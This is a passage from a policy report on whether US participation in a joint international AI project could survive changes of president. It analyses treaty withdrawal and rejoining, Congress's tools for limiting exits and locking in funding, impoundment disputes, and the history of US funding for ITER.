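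Congress reviewed the deal but did not make it law, and it left its sanctions laws in place. Obama had only suspended many of the sanctions, using waivers that a president had to keep renewing, so when Trump announced on 8 May 2018 that he was leaving the deal, he could bring them back by ending the waivers. He gave companies 90 or 180 days to wind down their business with Iran, and the last sanctions returned that November.

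Iran kept to the main limits for about a year and then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, much closer to the level used in weapons than the deal's limit of 3.67%. Biden wanted to revive the deal. He had rejoined the Paris Agreement by sending a letter, but this time he had to negotiate with Iran, which asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave again. Biden had no power to give one, and the talks failed. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned in September, after Britain, France and Germany triggered the deal's procedure for restoring them.

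Neither the Paris Agreement nor the Iran nuclear deal had Senate approval, yet Biden could return to Paris in 30 days and never managed to return to the Iran deal. He could rejoin Paris because almost 200 other parties had kept it running while the United States was away. American sanctions relief was one of the main things offered in the Iran deal, which fell apart once Trump withdrew that relief. A joint AI project that depended on American money and data centres would be more like the Iran deal. A later president might be entitled to rejoin, but by then little of the project might remain.

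### Can a president use the Senate's 1992 vote again?

The climate convention will still exist for the US to rejoin, and international law makes rejoining simple. A country becomes a party 90 days after sending the UN a document of acceptance, and it can then join the Paris Agreement in 30 days. Nevitt and Patel calculate that a president who took office in January 2029 could return the US to both within 120 days.

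American law is less clear. *Rejoining Treaties* (Galbraith, 2020) argues that the Senate's original consent usually survives a withdrawal. A later president could therefore rejoin without a new vote, unless the consent ruled this out or the Senate or Congress had since overridden it. Sue Biniaz, a former American climate negotiator who helped design the Paris Agreement, agrees, and she and Galbraith applied the argument to the convention in Just Security.

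The best-known criticism comes from Stephen Rademaker, a former assistant secretary of state, and concerns the Open Skies Treaty, which Trump left in 2020. The treaty lets its members make observation flights over one another's territory. *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?* (Rademaker, 2021) argues that the Senate's permission to ratify a treaty can be used only once. Otherwise, presidents could revive old commitments that today's Senate would never approve.

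Rademaker's main example is the mutual defence treaty with Taiwan, which the Senate approved in 1955 and Carter later ended. He warns that, under Galbraith's theory, a president might commit the country to a possible war with China by relying on a Senate vote taken many decades ago.

Galbraith (2021), in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, replies that a president could do this only if Congress had not overridden the old consent in the meantime. Supporters of her theory think Congress did so for Taiwan in 1979 by passing a law based on relations without a treaty. Rademaker answers that the president would decide whether Congress had implicitly cancelled its consent, and that courts might refuse to review that decision. This is a fair worry about defence treaties but a weaker objection to rejoining the climate convention, since Congress has passed nothing comparable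 about it.

Rademaker also compares treaties with appointments. The Senate uses almost the same words to approve a cabinet secretary, and nobody thinks a president could reappoint Donald Rumsfeld as defence secretary using his old confirmation. Galbraith answers that the Constitution treats the two differently. It requires the president to nominate an officer before the Senate consents, so a new nomination needs a new consent. It gives the president the power to "make" treaties with the Senate's consent but does not spell out the steps.

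Past practice partly supports Galbraith. Richard Nixon ratified the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations in 1972, seven years after the Senate had approved it, so consent clearly lasts beyond the Congress that gave it. But Nixon was using that consent for the first time. The International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific body, are closer precedents, because presidents withdrew the United States from both and later presidents rejoined without asking Congress again.

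However, the United States had joined both organisations under laws Congress had passed, not as treaties. Everyone agrees that an ordinary law stays in force until Congress repeals it, but whether a Senate resolution works the same way is disputed. Galbraith says she knows of no case in which the United States has rejoined a treaty. This is a reason to prefer a congressional-executive agreement for a joint AI project, because presidents have already used such laws to rejoin organisations.

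Her most persuasive argument answers Rademaker's claim that her theory would strengthen presidents at the Senate's expense. She points out that his version lets one president undo what two-thirds of the Senate approved, after which 34 senators could stop anyone from restoring it. If presidents may withdraw from treaties on their own, it seems odd to protect the Senate by making those withdrawals permanent.

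Experts still disagree about whether the US could rejoin without another Senate vote. Joanna Depledge, a climate negotiations researcher at the University of Cambridge, told Carbon Brief that "there is no way back now" because, in her view, the Senate would have to vote again. Gerrard says the question has never come before a court.

Even if somebody sued, courts might not rule on whether a president can rejoin the climate convention on the basis of the Senate's 1992 vote. A challenger would have to show a specific injury from the return, and Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, reports that courts might instead treat the dispute as a political one. Courts' reluctance to rule has helped presidents leave treaties, and it would probably help a president rejoin one. Nevitt and Patel think a future president will almost certainly be able to rely on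 the 1992 vote. Biden could have tested the argument by rejoining the Open Skies Treaty, but his administration decided against it in 2021.

A president who did not want to rely on the old vote could ask the Senate for a new one, or ask both houses for a law. Because of the filibuster, a law usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, which is hard to get but easier than the 67 needed for a treaty. Congress approved the first strategic arms agreement with the Soviet Union by law in 1972. But the Senate guards its role in approving treaties. In 1997 the House passed a bill to approve a change to a treaty on conventional forces in Europe, and the Senate ignored it and approved the change by its own two-thirds vote.

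Opponents of an agreement can also try to make it harder to rejoin. In January 2026, John Barrasso and 23 other Republicans introduced a bill that would bar the United States from joining or rejoining any climate agreement without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, according to The Washington Times (2026). The bill would also restrict spending on agreements that lacked this approval. If it became law, a president could not quickly rejoin the Paris Agreement as Biden did.

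The founders of an AI project could avoid most of this argument by having the original Senate resolution or act of Congress state that its approval also covers re-entry after a withdrawal. Senators might object, but they would be more likely to agree while they still supported the project than after a president had abandoned it.

### What the other countries did

No other party has followed the United States out of the climate convention. The European Union criticised the decision and promised to keep working with other countries (AFP's *Trump withdraws US from key climate treaty, deepening global pullback* (2026)). Such statements are easy to make, and it is too early to know whether governments will weaken their climate policies because of the American exit. Jake Schmidt of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, doubts that UN talks will make less progress without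 Trump's officials, but he accepts that a long absence could give reluctant governments an excuse to do little.

The evidence about money is somewhat better. The United States has provided around 30% of all voluntary contributions to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science for governments. When Trump cut American funding in 2017, other countries increased theirs, and the United States later resumed its payments. But all American contributions over the panel's history total about $67 million, less than Belfield's upper estimate of the cost of training a single frontier model in 2024. Other governments could cover that gap without much trouble, but they could not do the same for most of an AI project's capital.

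Depledge thinks the timing of an exit matters too. She expects climate cooperation to survive because much of the world is already moving towards cleaner energy, but says an American exit ten years earlier would have seriously threatened it. An AI project would likewise be most vulnerable to an exit in its first years, before it had produced a useful model.

A government that rejects an agreement can also pressure those that support it. In 2025, the Trump administration threatened countries with tariffs and negotiators with the loss of visas if they backed a plan to cut emissions from shipping. Governments then failed to agree and delayed the plan. If the United States left a joint AI project, it could pressure the remaining members more directly by restricting exports of advanced chips to them.

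Iran's reaction is the clearest case of a withdrawal changing a partner's demands. After the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, Iran wanted protection against the next president as well as promises from the current one. Allies might react more mildly, since Iran and the United States were already enemies, but a country that had lost money in one American withdrawal would have good reason to ask for similar protection before paying again.

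### How much is an easy return worth?

In all three cases, a determined president was able to leave. The form of the agreement mattered more for how easily a successor could rejoin. Biden needed nobody's permission to rejoin the Paris Agreement, but a future president may need the votes of 67 senators to rejoin the UN climate convention. One possible lesson is that a project should choose the form that is easiest to rejoin.

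Whether a treaty is better than an executive agreement depends on how much damage an absence does. Suppose each election has a 50% chance of producing a president who would leave an executive agreement, and every other president would rejoin it. After any election, the United States has a 50% chance of being a member. Now suppose the chance of electing a president who would leave a treaty is only 20%, because presidents are more reluctant to leave one, but nobody can ever rejoin. The chance of still being a member is 80% after one election, 64% after two, 51% after three and 41% after four. The treaty gives a higher chance of membership until the fourth election and a lower chance from then on.

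These numbers are invented, and Trump's record gives little reason to think that a treaty would deter a president so strongly. But they show why the answer may differ between climate and AI. A country that leaves Paris for four years can come back and resume cutting its emissions. After the same absence from an AI project it would be far behind, so unbroken membership matters most. The chance of staying in through three elections is 51% under the treaty and 12.5% under the executive agreement.

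If Galbraith is right, a treaty could offer both advantages, because a friendly president could also rejoin it. But the United States might also need the other members' consent. A country that belongs to the climate convention can rejoin Paris without asking the other members. The members of an AI project might have replaced American money and chips in the meantime, and they would probably want to vote on whether to let the United States back in and what it should pay.

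## Can laws and budgets commit a country beyond the next election?

Because presidents have left agreements of every legal form, the partners in a joint AI project might ask Congress for more protection. Congress could pass a law restricting withdrawal or fund the project years in advance. It has tried both for other programmes and found it easier to make withdrawal awkward than to prevent it.

### Permission without money

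Congress gives a project its legal basis by passing an authorization. For ITER this was the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which let the secretary of energy negotiate American membership. The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory reported that the government could spend nothing on construction until 60 days after the secretary had explained to Congress how it would pay for ITER without taking money from other science programmes. Congress also gave itself 120 days to review the finished agreement. The U.S. Department of Energy (2006) promised to send Congress the text once negotiators had initialled it in May 2006.

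An authorization is useful because a later administration cannot then claim that Congress never agreed to the project, but it does not oblige anyone to pay. Current law authorizes American participation in ITER's construction and operation, according to FindLaw, and the U.S. Code's *Fusion energy sciences program* sets out sums for particular years, including $419.25 million for fiscal 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* reports that Congress appropriated $240 million for that year, or 57% of the authorized amount. This was legal because an authorized sum is only a guide for later budgets.

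### A law against leaving NATO

Congress can also forbid the president to leave an international agreement. In July 2023 the Senate voted 65–28 for an amendment by Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican, to protect American membership of NATO. Its supporters were worried that Trump might return to office, according to Marine Corps Times' *With eyes on Trump, Senate votes to make NATO withdrawal harder* (2023).

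The amendment became section 1250A of the annual defence act for fiscal 2024. Under the text in the U.S. Code, the president may not suspend or end American membership of NATO unless two-thirds of the senators present agree or Congress passes an act that allows it. Before giving notice, the president must also consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses and write to them at least 180 days ahead. The Congressional Research Service's *The North Atlantic Treaty* adds that the section bans federal spending to support a withdrawal. According to the service, no other law stops a president from withdrawing from a treaty unilaterally.

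The spending ban gives officials a personal reason to refuse to help with a withdrawal, since knowingly violating such a ban can be a crime. But sending a withdrawal letter requires almost no spending.

Critics of section 1250A argue that the Constitution makes the president responsible for diplomacy, including ending treaties. If that power belongs to the president alone, Congress cannot remove it by law. The Justice Department has objected even to a mandatory waiting period before withdrawal, and a ban goes much further. Defenders answer that the Constitution gives Congress powers over spending, commerce and the armed forces, and that presidents have the least authority when they act against a law. They also have a better case than Goldwater had against Carter, because Congress formally stated its opposition by passing section 1250A, and Justice Powell found no such formal opposition in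 Goldwater's case. A court could still refuse to decide, as the Supreme Court did then.

Even if courts enforced a similar law for an AI project, a president could keep the country in the project and contribute very little. Trump said in 2023 that he had told NATO leaders he would not protect countries that were behind on their contributions. An alliance loses much of its value if its strongest member might not defend the others, and a ban on withdrawal does not remove that doubt. The host of an AI project could likewise remain a member for years while repeatedly delaying delivery of its chips.

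### Leaving the WHO without paying

The American exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) is the best test of a legal condition on leaving. The WHO's constitution has no withdrawal clause because its founders wanted every country to belong. The U.S. Congress's *Joint Resolution* (1948), which authorized American membership, therefore reserved a right to leave, provided the United States gave one year's notice and met its financial obligations in full for the organisation's current fiscal year. The other members accepted this, and no other country has such a right.

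Trump ordered the withdrawal on 20 January 2025. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) dates the notice to 22 January, effective exactly a year later, and cites the joint resolution as the basis. So the United States met the first condition.

It did not meet the second. *Stars and Stripes No Longer Flying at WHO* (Fletcher, 2026) puts the unpaid dues at $130.3 million for 2024, when Biden was president, and the same amount for 2025. The Associated Press (2026) gives a total of just over $133 million, which looks like a single year's dues. An official told the Associated Press that the country had no obligation to pay before leaving. *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, a fact sheet from the US health department (HHS), declares the legal process complete and does not mention the debt.

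The official had a little room to argue, because the resolution does not say explicitly that the country must pay before it leaves, or whether the "current" year is the year of the notice or of the departure. But the resolution most naturally reads as making payment a condition of leaving, and the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* interprets it that way too. Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law at Georgetown University, argues that the president also needed an act of Congress to leave, because the country had joined by one. The Congressional Research Service considers this question open and warns that courts may refuse to decide it.

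The other members could do very little about the missing money. NDTV's *Global Health Alert* reports that diplomats generally preferred to leave the American position in a "grey zone". The WHO says its governing bodies are still considering the withdrawal notice. In May 2026 a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed to suspend US voting rights from May 2027 if about $280 million remained unpaid, according to Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* (2026). Gian Luca Burci, a former WHO legal counsel, takes this to mean that the WHO still considers the United States a member. But it is hard to punish a government by suspending its vote in an organization it says it has already left. Meanwhile, the WHO cut its planned budget by 21% and laid off nearly a quarter of its staff.

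Argentina announced in February 2025 that it was leaving the World Health Organization (WHO), although it had reserved no right to do so. The World Health Assembly took note of Argentina's message and decided that no further action was desirable for now, according to WHO's *Member States establish joint process to support reforms of global health architecture*. Argentina stopped taking part, as did the United States, which had a conditional right to leave.

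The unpaid debt may be more useful to a future president who wants to return. Gostin and his colleague Sam Halabi argue in Al-Ittihad's *«الصحة العالمية» وسياسة «الباب المفتوح»* (2026) that the United States never completed its withdrawal, so the assembly could restore the country's vote as soon as it paid. There is a precedent in the Soviet Union and six of its allies, which announced in 1949 and 1950 that they were leaving. The WHO refused to accept this and listed them as inactive. They came back a few years later after paying a fraction of what they owed, without having to rejoin.

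The founders of an AI project could improve on the 1948 condition by stating that an exit has no legal effect until the payment arrives, which years the payment must cover, and who can sue. This would remove the official's argument. But a president willing to ignore the law might also ignore a clearer one, and judges would still have to agree to hear the case.

### How long does an appropriation last?

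US funding for the WHO was easy to stop partly because Congress had never set money aside specifically for it. As the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal from the World Health Organization* explains, Congress put lump sums into general accounts and let each administration decide how much the organisation would get. A joint AI project should at least seek its own line in the budget.

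How long the money stays available also matters. An appropriation lets an agency make obligations, which are legally binding commitments such as signed contracts and awarded grants. The agency usually has to make them by a deadline, after which it loses any money it has not committed. The American fiscal year ends on 30 September.

| Appropriation | When the agency can commit the money | How a later government can stop it |
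|---|---|---|
| Annual | Within one fiscal year | Congress provides less the next year, or nothing |
| Multiyear | Within a fixed period of two or more years | Congress cancels what is left, or the president delays until the deadline passes |
| No-year | At any time until the money runs out | Congress cancels what is left, or the president holds it back |
| Advance | From the start of a later fiscal year | Congress cancels it before or after that year begins |

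An annual appropriation lets a new government leave quietly every autumn, because the project gets nothing until Congress acts. Under the other three types of funding, the money continues unless opponents act to stop it. No-year money is the hardest of the four for a president to block by delay, because there is no deadline for spending it. A president can close a no-year account after two years without payments, but only by finding that its purpose has been carried out, which would be hard to justify for a half-built data centre.

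Congress can take back money of any type by passing a new law, a step called a rescission. Since the 1970s, for example, Congress had approved money two years ahead for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which funds local radio and television stations, to protect it from political pressure. In June 2025 Trump asked Congress to cancel the next two years of funding, worth $1.1 billion. Congress agreed in July, and the corporation soon announced that it would close.

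The voting rules made this easier. Spending bills usually need 60 votes in the Senate, but a bill that approves a president's rescission request needs only a simple majority. The broadcasting cut passed with 51 votes. A joint AI project would therefore normally need votes from both parties to get funding, but one party with a narrow majority could cancel any money the project had not yet committed.

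### When a president refuses to spend

Presidents can also decline to spend the money, which is known as impoundment. Richard Nixon did this so often that Congress passed the Impoundment Control Act in 1974. The act lets a president delay spending within the fiscal year (a deferral) or ask Congress to cancel it permanently (a rescission). The president may freeze the money for up to 45 days while Congress considers a rescission, but must release it if Congress does nothing.

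In a "pocket rescission", the president proposes to cancel funds so late in the fiscal year that they expire before the 45 days for which they can be withheld are over. On 28 August 2025 the Trump administration proposed to cancel $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The 45 days would last until at least 12 October, but the money expired on 30 September. The Impoundment Control Act allows Congress to ignore such a request, but the money would lapse anyway. A White House statement, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*, called this a pocket rescission.

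The White House budget office argues that the act's wording permits the manoeuvre, because Congress limited withholding near the end of the year for deferrals but chose not to do so for rescissions. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the administration also relies on a 1975 opinion by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO had called the timing problem a "major deficiency" in the act, and Congress has since amended the act twice without fixing it. Legislative Procedure's *Pocket Rescissions Are Not Illegal* also defends the practice.

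GAO no longer accepts this reading. It attributes the change to new Supreme Court cases and amendments to the act, and concluded in 2018 that a president may not withhold money until it expires. According to GAO's *Impoundment Control Act*, agencies must get the money back in time to spend it sensibly. GAO also has a constitutional argument, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let presidents cancel individual items of spending, because only Congress can repeal what it has enacted. The administration replies that a pocket rescission repeals nothing, since the money lapses on the date Congress chose.

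The budget office is right that the act contains no explicit ban, but its reading leaves the 45-day limit with almost no purpose. Under the act, the money must go out if Congress does nothing. On the office's reading, a president who waits until late August can withhold the money for good without any action by Congress.

The courts have mostly avoided the question by ruling on who may sue. On 13 August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that charities expecting foreign aid could not enforce the act and that only the GAO could, MeriTalk reports. The charities then won an order from a district judge on 3 September by another legal route, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for $4 billion of the aid. The majority thought the government had made a strong enough case, for that early stage, that the act barred the charities'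 suit. The justices also gave the president's conduct of foreign policy more weight than the charities' needs, according to the Washington Times (2025). The majority stressed that its ruling was not final, but the money expired four days later.

The foreign policy reasoning is bad for a joint AI project, because the project's American funding would also go to an international undertaking, and a president would certainly describe stopping it as foreign policy.

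Trump used the method again in September 2026 to cancel about $810 million, mostly for domestic programmes. Several states, a group of housing charities and an association of education grant recipients sued, according to Roll Call's *Court challenges mount over Trump’s funding clawback* (2026). One judge paused the expiry of $56 million in housing grants while the case continued.

The GAO has the clearest right to sue but had not done so by mid-October. It had just found that the White House illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health research, the latest of more than half a dozen such findings, according to fedbudgetguy's running list of press reports, *Recent Developments on Impoundments, Apportionments, Grants*. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate's spending committee, thought the GAO was wary of going to court because it had only an acting head. The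 Senate had also failed in January to pass a ban on pocket rescissions. Their legality therefore remained unsettled more than a year after they were first used, and the president had kept most of the money from going out.

No-year money would protect an AI project from this trick, but not from slow payment. The White House budget office releases appropriations to agencies in portions. In March 2026 *Science* reported, in an article fedbudgetguy lists, that the office was using this routine step to hold back research money. An AI project could receive every dollar Congress had promised and still be too far behind to catch up if its chips came a year late.

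### Seven years at a time

European governments have moved some of these decisions out of reach of a single election. The European Union sets its financial framework for seven years, currently 2021 to 2027, with a ceiling on each broad category of spending that the annual budgets must respect. The European Parliament must consent to the framework, and all the member governments must agree to it and to any later change in the ceilings, so a newly elected government cannot lower them alone. It also cannot choose what its country pays, because the members have already agreed on a formula. If it refused to pay, the Commission could take it to the EU's court.

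However, unanimity also allows one hostile government to block anything new. In December 2023 Hungary vetoed an increase in the framework that included aid for Ukraine, and the other members took until February to secure its agreement. They paid for part of the increase by cutting Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. An AI laboratory could lose money to an unforeseen crisis in the same way. The timing is also awkward for EFAI, the European AI laboratory, which is due to open only months before the current framework ends.

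The European Space Agency has two kinds of spending. Every member must help fund a core that includes the science programme, in proportion to national income. Members set the core budget unanimously for five years at a time, and they agree on the next five years at the end of the third, so two funded years remain if the talks fail. For most other work, such as rockets and Earth observation, governments choose which programmes to join. Ministers meet about every three years to subscribe to a share of a whole programme, not just one year of it. A member may leave such a programme if its expected cost rises by more than 20%. AI training costs have grown so fast that a similar rule would let every member leave a joint AI project within months.

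CERN's members pay assessed contributions, which are calculated from their national income. The CERN Council adopts the budget by a two-thirds majority, so a government that wants to spend less can be outvoted and still owe its full contribution.

Assessed contributions can still go unpaid. WHO dues are assessed, and the United States did not pay them. CERN's system has worked among governments that wanted to remain in CERN. The EU's is stronger, partly because of its court and partly because a government that stopped paying would endanger its other membership benefits, including farm subsidies and access to the common market. A separate AI project could withhold only its own AI, which may not be worth much in the early years.

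### What a signed contract can still protect

All these arrangements depend on laws, and one legislature normally cannot stop the next from changing a law. Both get their powers from the same constitution, so the second can repeal anything the first could enact. Chief Justice John Marshall stated this principle in *Fletcher v. Peck* in 1810.

A special voting rule does not solve the problem if an ordinary law creates it. In 2011 the British Parliament passed an act under which an early election normally required the support of two-thirds of the House of Commons. Boris Johnson failed three times to get two-thirds in 2019. His government then set an election date through a short new law that needed only a simple majority. A constitutional amendment would be harder to reverse, but few countries seem likely to amend their constitutions for a computing project.

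In Marshall's case, however, the Supreme Court also ruled that a legislature could repeal a law but not undo the rights people had already acquired under it. Members of Georgia's legislature had taken bribes to sell a huge area of land cheaply, and their successors cancelled the sale. The Court held that the cancellation could not take the land from people who had since bought it in good faith. The constitutional clause behind that ruling restrains only the states. Congress can break a contract, though the United States then usually owes compensation.

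The main reason to commit money early is that a later government can recover less of it once it is under contract or spent. Suppose Congress gives a project $12 billion in no-year money. Before the next election, the project signs contracts for $9 billion of chips and buildings, and suppliers deliver $6 billion worth. A hostile government can take back the uncommitted $3 billion without breaking any contract. Cancelling the undelivered $3 billion might cost it $1 billion in compensation. It would save at most $5 billion of the original $12 billion, and the project would keep the chips already delivered. Forethought's proposal that members buy equity would go further, because money already paid into the project is no longer in an account from which Congress can take it back.

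Court rulings over the past two years suggest that committing money makes it safer, but still far from secure. In July 2026 a federal judge in Boston barred the administration from cancelling billions of dollars in grants under a vague clause about agency priorities. Casey (2026), in *Federal judge bars Trump administration from using obscure clause*, quotes her view that conditions on federal money must be unambiguous. Also in 2026, the Supreme Court left in place an order to keep paying $59 million in research grants, according to Mint's *Trump Rejected by Supreme Court in Bid to End ‘DEI’ Grants*. That case depended on the researchers' freedom of speech, which would do little to protect funding for a data centre. And in August 2025 the Supreme Court had allowed nearly $800 million of cuts to health research grants while the litigation continued.

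The Energy Department, a likely home for the American share of an AI project, has cancelled 155 energy and infrastructure projects worth $9.1 billion, nearly a third of the total by value, and let $19.6 billion worth continue, according to a GAO audit on fedbudgetguy's list. Most federal contracts let the government cancel for its own convenience if it pays for the work done and the cost of winding down. A joint project would be better protected by contracts that allow cancellation on much narrower grounds and require the government to pay more if it cancels.

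Officials also cannot normally sign contracts for money that Congress has not yet provided. A law that itself promises payment can partly get around this limit. In 2010 Congress passed a law under which the government "shall pay" health insurers for certain losses, and later Congresses refused to appropriate the money. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the government still owed the insurers about $12 billion, because Congress had created the debt and had never repealed it. A law that promised payments to an AI project in the same terms might survive years in which Congress provided no money. The promise would have to be in American law, because a separate statute generally prevents the court that hears such claims from considering any that depend on a treaty. A later Congress could also repeal the promise for any year that had not yet begun.

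Committing money early suits a fusion reactor better than it suits AI, because AI training costs rise so quickly. Belfield's estimates imply a thousandfold rise in ten years, or roughly a doubling every year. If a joint project cost 1 unit in its first year and doubled annually, it would cost 15 units over a four-year presidential term and 240 over the next. A government that paid for its whole term in advance would cover about 6% of the two-term total. To protect the second term as well, it would have to set aside 16 times the cost of its own term, much of it for chips that nobody had designed yet.

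## What happened when Congress cut off ITER?

The United States' role in ITER shows how yearly budgets can undermine a joint project. ITER is an experimental reactor designed to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can release ten times as much power as it takes to start the reaction. The European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States are building it in southern France and expect full operation in 2039.

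### Leaving while ITER was still a design

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev proposed ITER at their Geneva summit in 1985, partly to ease the tension of the arms race. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and several European countries then agreed to design a reactor. Congress turned against the project in 1998, when the design agreement ran out. According to GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014), lawmakers thought the reactor was too big and too expensive, and doubted that its technical basis was sound. The United States stopped taking part in 1999.

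The other members carried on without the United States and designed a smaller reactor that they expected to cost about $5 billion. In January 2003, George W. Bush announced that the United States would rejoin, after scientific advances had made American officials more confident in the new design. China and South Korea joined that year and India in 2005, and the members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006.

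This exit did little harm and may have improved the project. The other members shrank the reactor, and the United States came back to a cheaper design that addressed some of its complaints. They could shrink it because it existed only on paper. The members of a joint AI project would be just as free to scale down their plans before they ordered their chips, but much less free afterwards.

Under the 2006 agreement, the United States took on one eleventh of the construction cost, mostly as equipment from American companies. The estimated cost of its contribution had already risen from $513 million to $924 million, after the government consulted American manufacturers and added a reserve for unexpected costs (Fusion Power Associates, *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER*, 2005). A $198 million allowance for inflation during construction brought the total to $1.122 billion.

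### How $160 million became zero

For fiscal 2008, which began in October 2007, Bush asked Congress for $160 million for ITER, up from $60 million the year before. In June, the spending committees of both houses approved the full amount he requested for fusion research, including ITER.

*ITER: Looking Back, Looking Ahead* (American Institute of Physics, 2008) reproduces what the House and Senate committees wrote about ITER, including some misgivings. The House committee complained that ITER was taking most of the growth in the fusion budget, and told the energy department to put any money ITER could not use that year into domestic research. The Senate committee said ITER was one of several projects that had crowded out other science.

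Congress cut ITER's funding in a budget dispute that had little to do with fusion. Democrats controlled Congress and wanted to spend more than Bush did, and he threatened to veto bills that exceeded his total. In December they gave in, merged eleven spending bills into one and cut it to fit. The bill provided $0 for the American contribution to ITER and $10.7 million for related research. An accompanying statement barred the department from making up the difference with money from other fusion programmes. The ITER agreement had taken effect about two months earlier, on 24 October.

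John Marburger, Bush's science adviser, expected the department to find the money anyway, according to Fusion Power Associates' *Congress Axes U.S. ITER Funding* (2007). The department could still have asked Congress for permission to use money from outside the fusion programme. But on 10 January 2008 Raymond Orbach, its under secretary for science, wrote to ITER's director-general, Kaname Ikeda, that the United States would defer its cash payment that year, postpone some design and research, and delay ordering the equipment that took longest to make. Orbach's letter, printed in full in Fusion Power Associates' *USDOE Reacts to ITER Funding Cuts* (2008), also said that the United States was "firmly committed" to its obligations and would keep its staff at ITER and its seat on the project's governing council.

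Senator Lamar Alexander, a Republican, tried to embarrass his colleagues into paying. The American ITER office is based in his state, Tennessee. At a hearing in April he told Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, that Congress had made an "embarrassing mistake" and that by failing to pay $160 million, the country might become liable for $750 million under the agreement. In the exchange that AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008) quotes, Rice said she hoped Congress would fund ITER fully but did not confirm the figure. The $750 million is better read as an argument for paying than as an amount the country owed, since missing a payment is different from withdrawing, which the agreement did not yet allow.

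Some more money did arrive. GAO later put American funding for the year at $26 million, and the extra probably came from a supplemental spending law that Congress passed that summer.

For the next fiscal year, 2009, Bush asked for $214.5 million, but Congress had not passed a full budget when the year began. It made about $20.5 million available to ITER for the first five months, according to AIP's *NRC Committee Reviews DOE Fusion Plan* (2008). In February 2009, House and Senate negotiators agreed on $124 million, or 58% of the request. The American ITER team had by then struggled for two years to keep even a minimal staff, according to Fusion Power Associates' *U.S. Set to Receive ITER Funding* (2009).

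### Did Congress turn against ITER?

Marburger thought the cut "made no sense at all", because lawmakers had raised no objections to ITER itself. Physics Today's *US falters on commitments to international science projects* (2008) explains the cut as payback. When Bush forced the leaders of Congress to find savings, they looked for them in his own priorities, which included the physical sciences. Even the research money survived only because of an oversight.

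The budget fight explains why Congress needed savings, but not why so much of the money came from ITER. The project made up less than 4% of Bush's request for the energy department's Office of Science. Based on the figures in AIP's *Budget Cycle Closing With Disappointing DOE Science Outcome* (2007), which exclude money lawmakers had reserved for particular local projects, ITER accounted for about 30% of the office's shortfall. Congress gave supercomputing and biological research more than Bush had requested, and domestic fusion research slightly more, as the House committee had wanted in June. Marburger's claim that nobody had objected to ITER is therefore too generous.

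Still, there is little sign that Congress wanted to leave ITER. Neither house voted on the project separately, both had been ready to fund it six months earlier, and Congress resumed substantial funding the following year.

ITER was easy to cut. Most of its money was new, so few people depended on it yet. Physics Today's *Increased funding for physical sciences evaporates after budget showdown* (2008) reports that the same bill led Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, to plan 200 layoffs, while the ITER cut had no immediate effect on jobs. A joint AI project could lose a year's money in the same way even if most of Congress supported it, especially while it had few staff and a fast-growing budget.

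### Opposition, cuts and recoveries

Serious opposition came later, as the cost rose. By 2013 the energy department expected the American share to cost $3.9 billion, about three and a half times its estimate when the country signed. Dianne Feinstein, the Democrat who chaired the Senate subcommittee responsible for the department's budget, tried to end American participation through the spending bill for fiscal 2015, according to AIP. Alexander, who had defended ITER in 2008, joined her and three other senators in asking GAO to investigate the costs, but Congress kept funding the project.

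In 2016 the Department of Energy advised Congress to stay in ITER, although it now put the American share at $4 billion to $6.5 billion. In its *Report on the U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016), the department promised to insist on more openness from ITER's managers and to keep cash payments to the minimum the project needed. According to AIP, the department estimated that starting the reactor by 2025 would require American contributions of up to $275 million in some years. Funding instead fell by more than half in 2017, then recovered in 2018 and nearly doubled in 2020.

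The table shows American funding for ITER. The figures up to 2024 come from the Congressional Research Service and are in 2023 dollars. The last two come from the Department of Energy and, like the amounts in the right-hand column, are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Funding ($ million) | Requests and events |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 90 | The members sign the ITER agreement |
| 2008 | 37 | Bush requests $160 million; Congress at first provides $10.7 million, for research only |
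| 2009 | 180 | Bush requests $214.5 million; Congress provides $124 million |
| 2010 | 189 | Congress provides $135 million |
| 2011 | 109 | Congress provides $80 million |
| 2012 | 140 | Congress provides $105 million |
| 2013 | 162 | Congress provides $124 million |
| 2014 | 255 | Congress provides $200 million |
| 2015 | 192 | Obama requests $150 million and gets roughly that; Feinstein tries to end participation |
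| 2016 | 147 | The energy department advises staying |
| 2017 | 62 | Funding falls by 58% |
| 2018 | 146 | Funding returns to its 2016 level |
| 2019 | 156 | |
| 2020 | 280 | The highest figure in the series |
| 2021 | 265 | Congress reaffirms American participation by law (December 2020) |
| 2022 | 248 | |
| 2023 | 242 | |
| 2024 | 240 | |
| 2025 | 200 | Biden requests $225 million |
| 2026 | 171 | Trump requests $77.5 million |

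Since 2025 the president and Congress have swapped their 2008 roles. For fiscal 2026 Trump's administration requested only $77.5 million for ITER, all of it for equipment, and nothing for the cash that members owe the ITER Organization, which manages the project. Congress provided more than twice as much. The Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 request, *Fusion Energy Sciences*, again includes $77.5 million and no cash. The department is reassessing ITER's place in American fusion policy, and the White House wants to spend the savings on domestic fusion technology.

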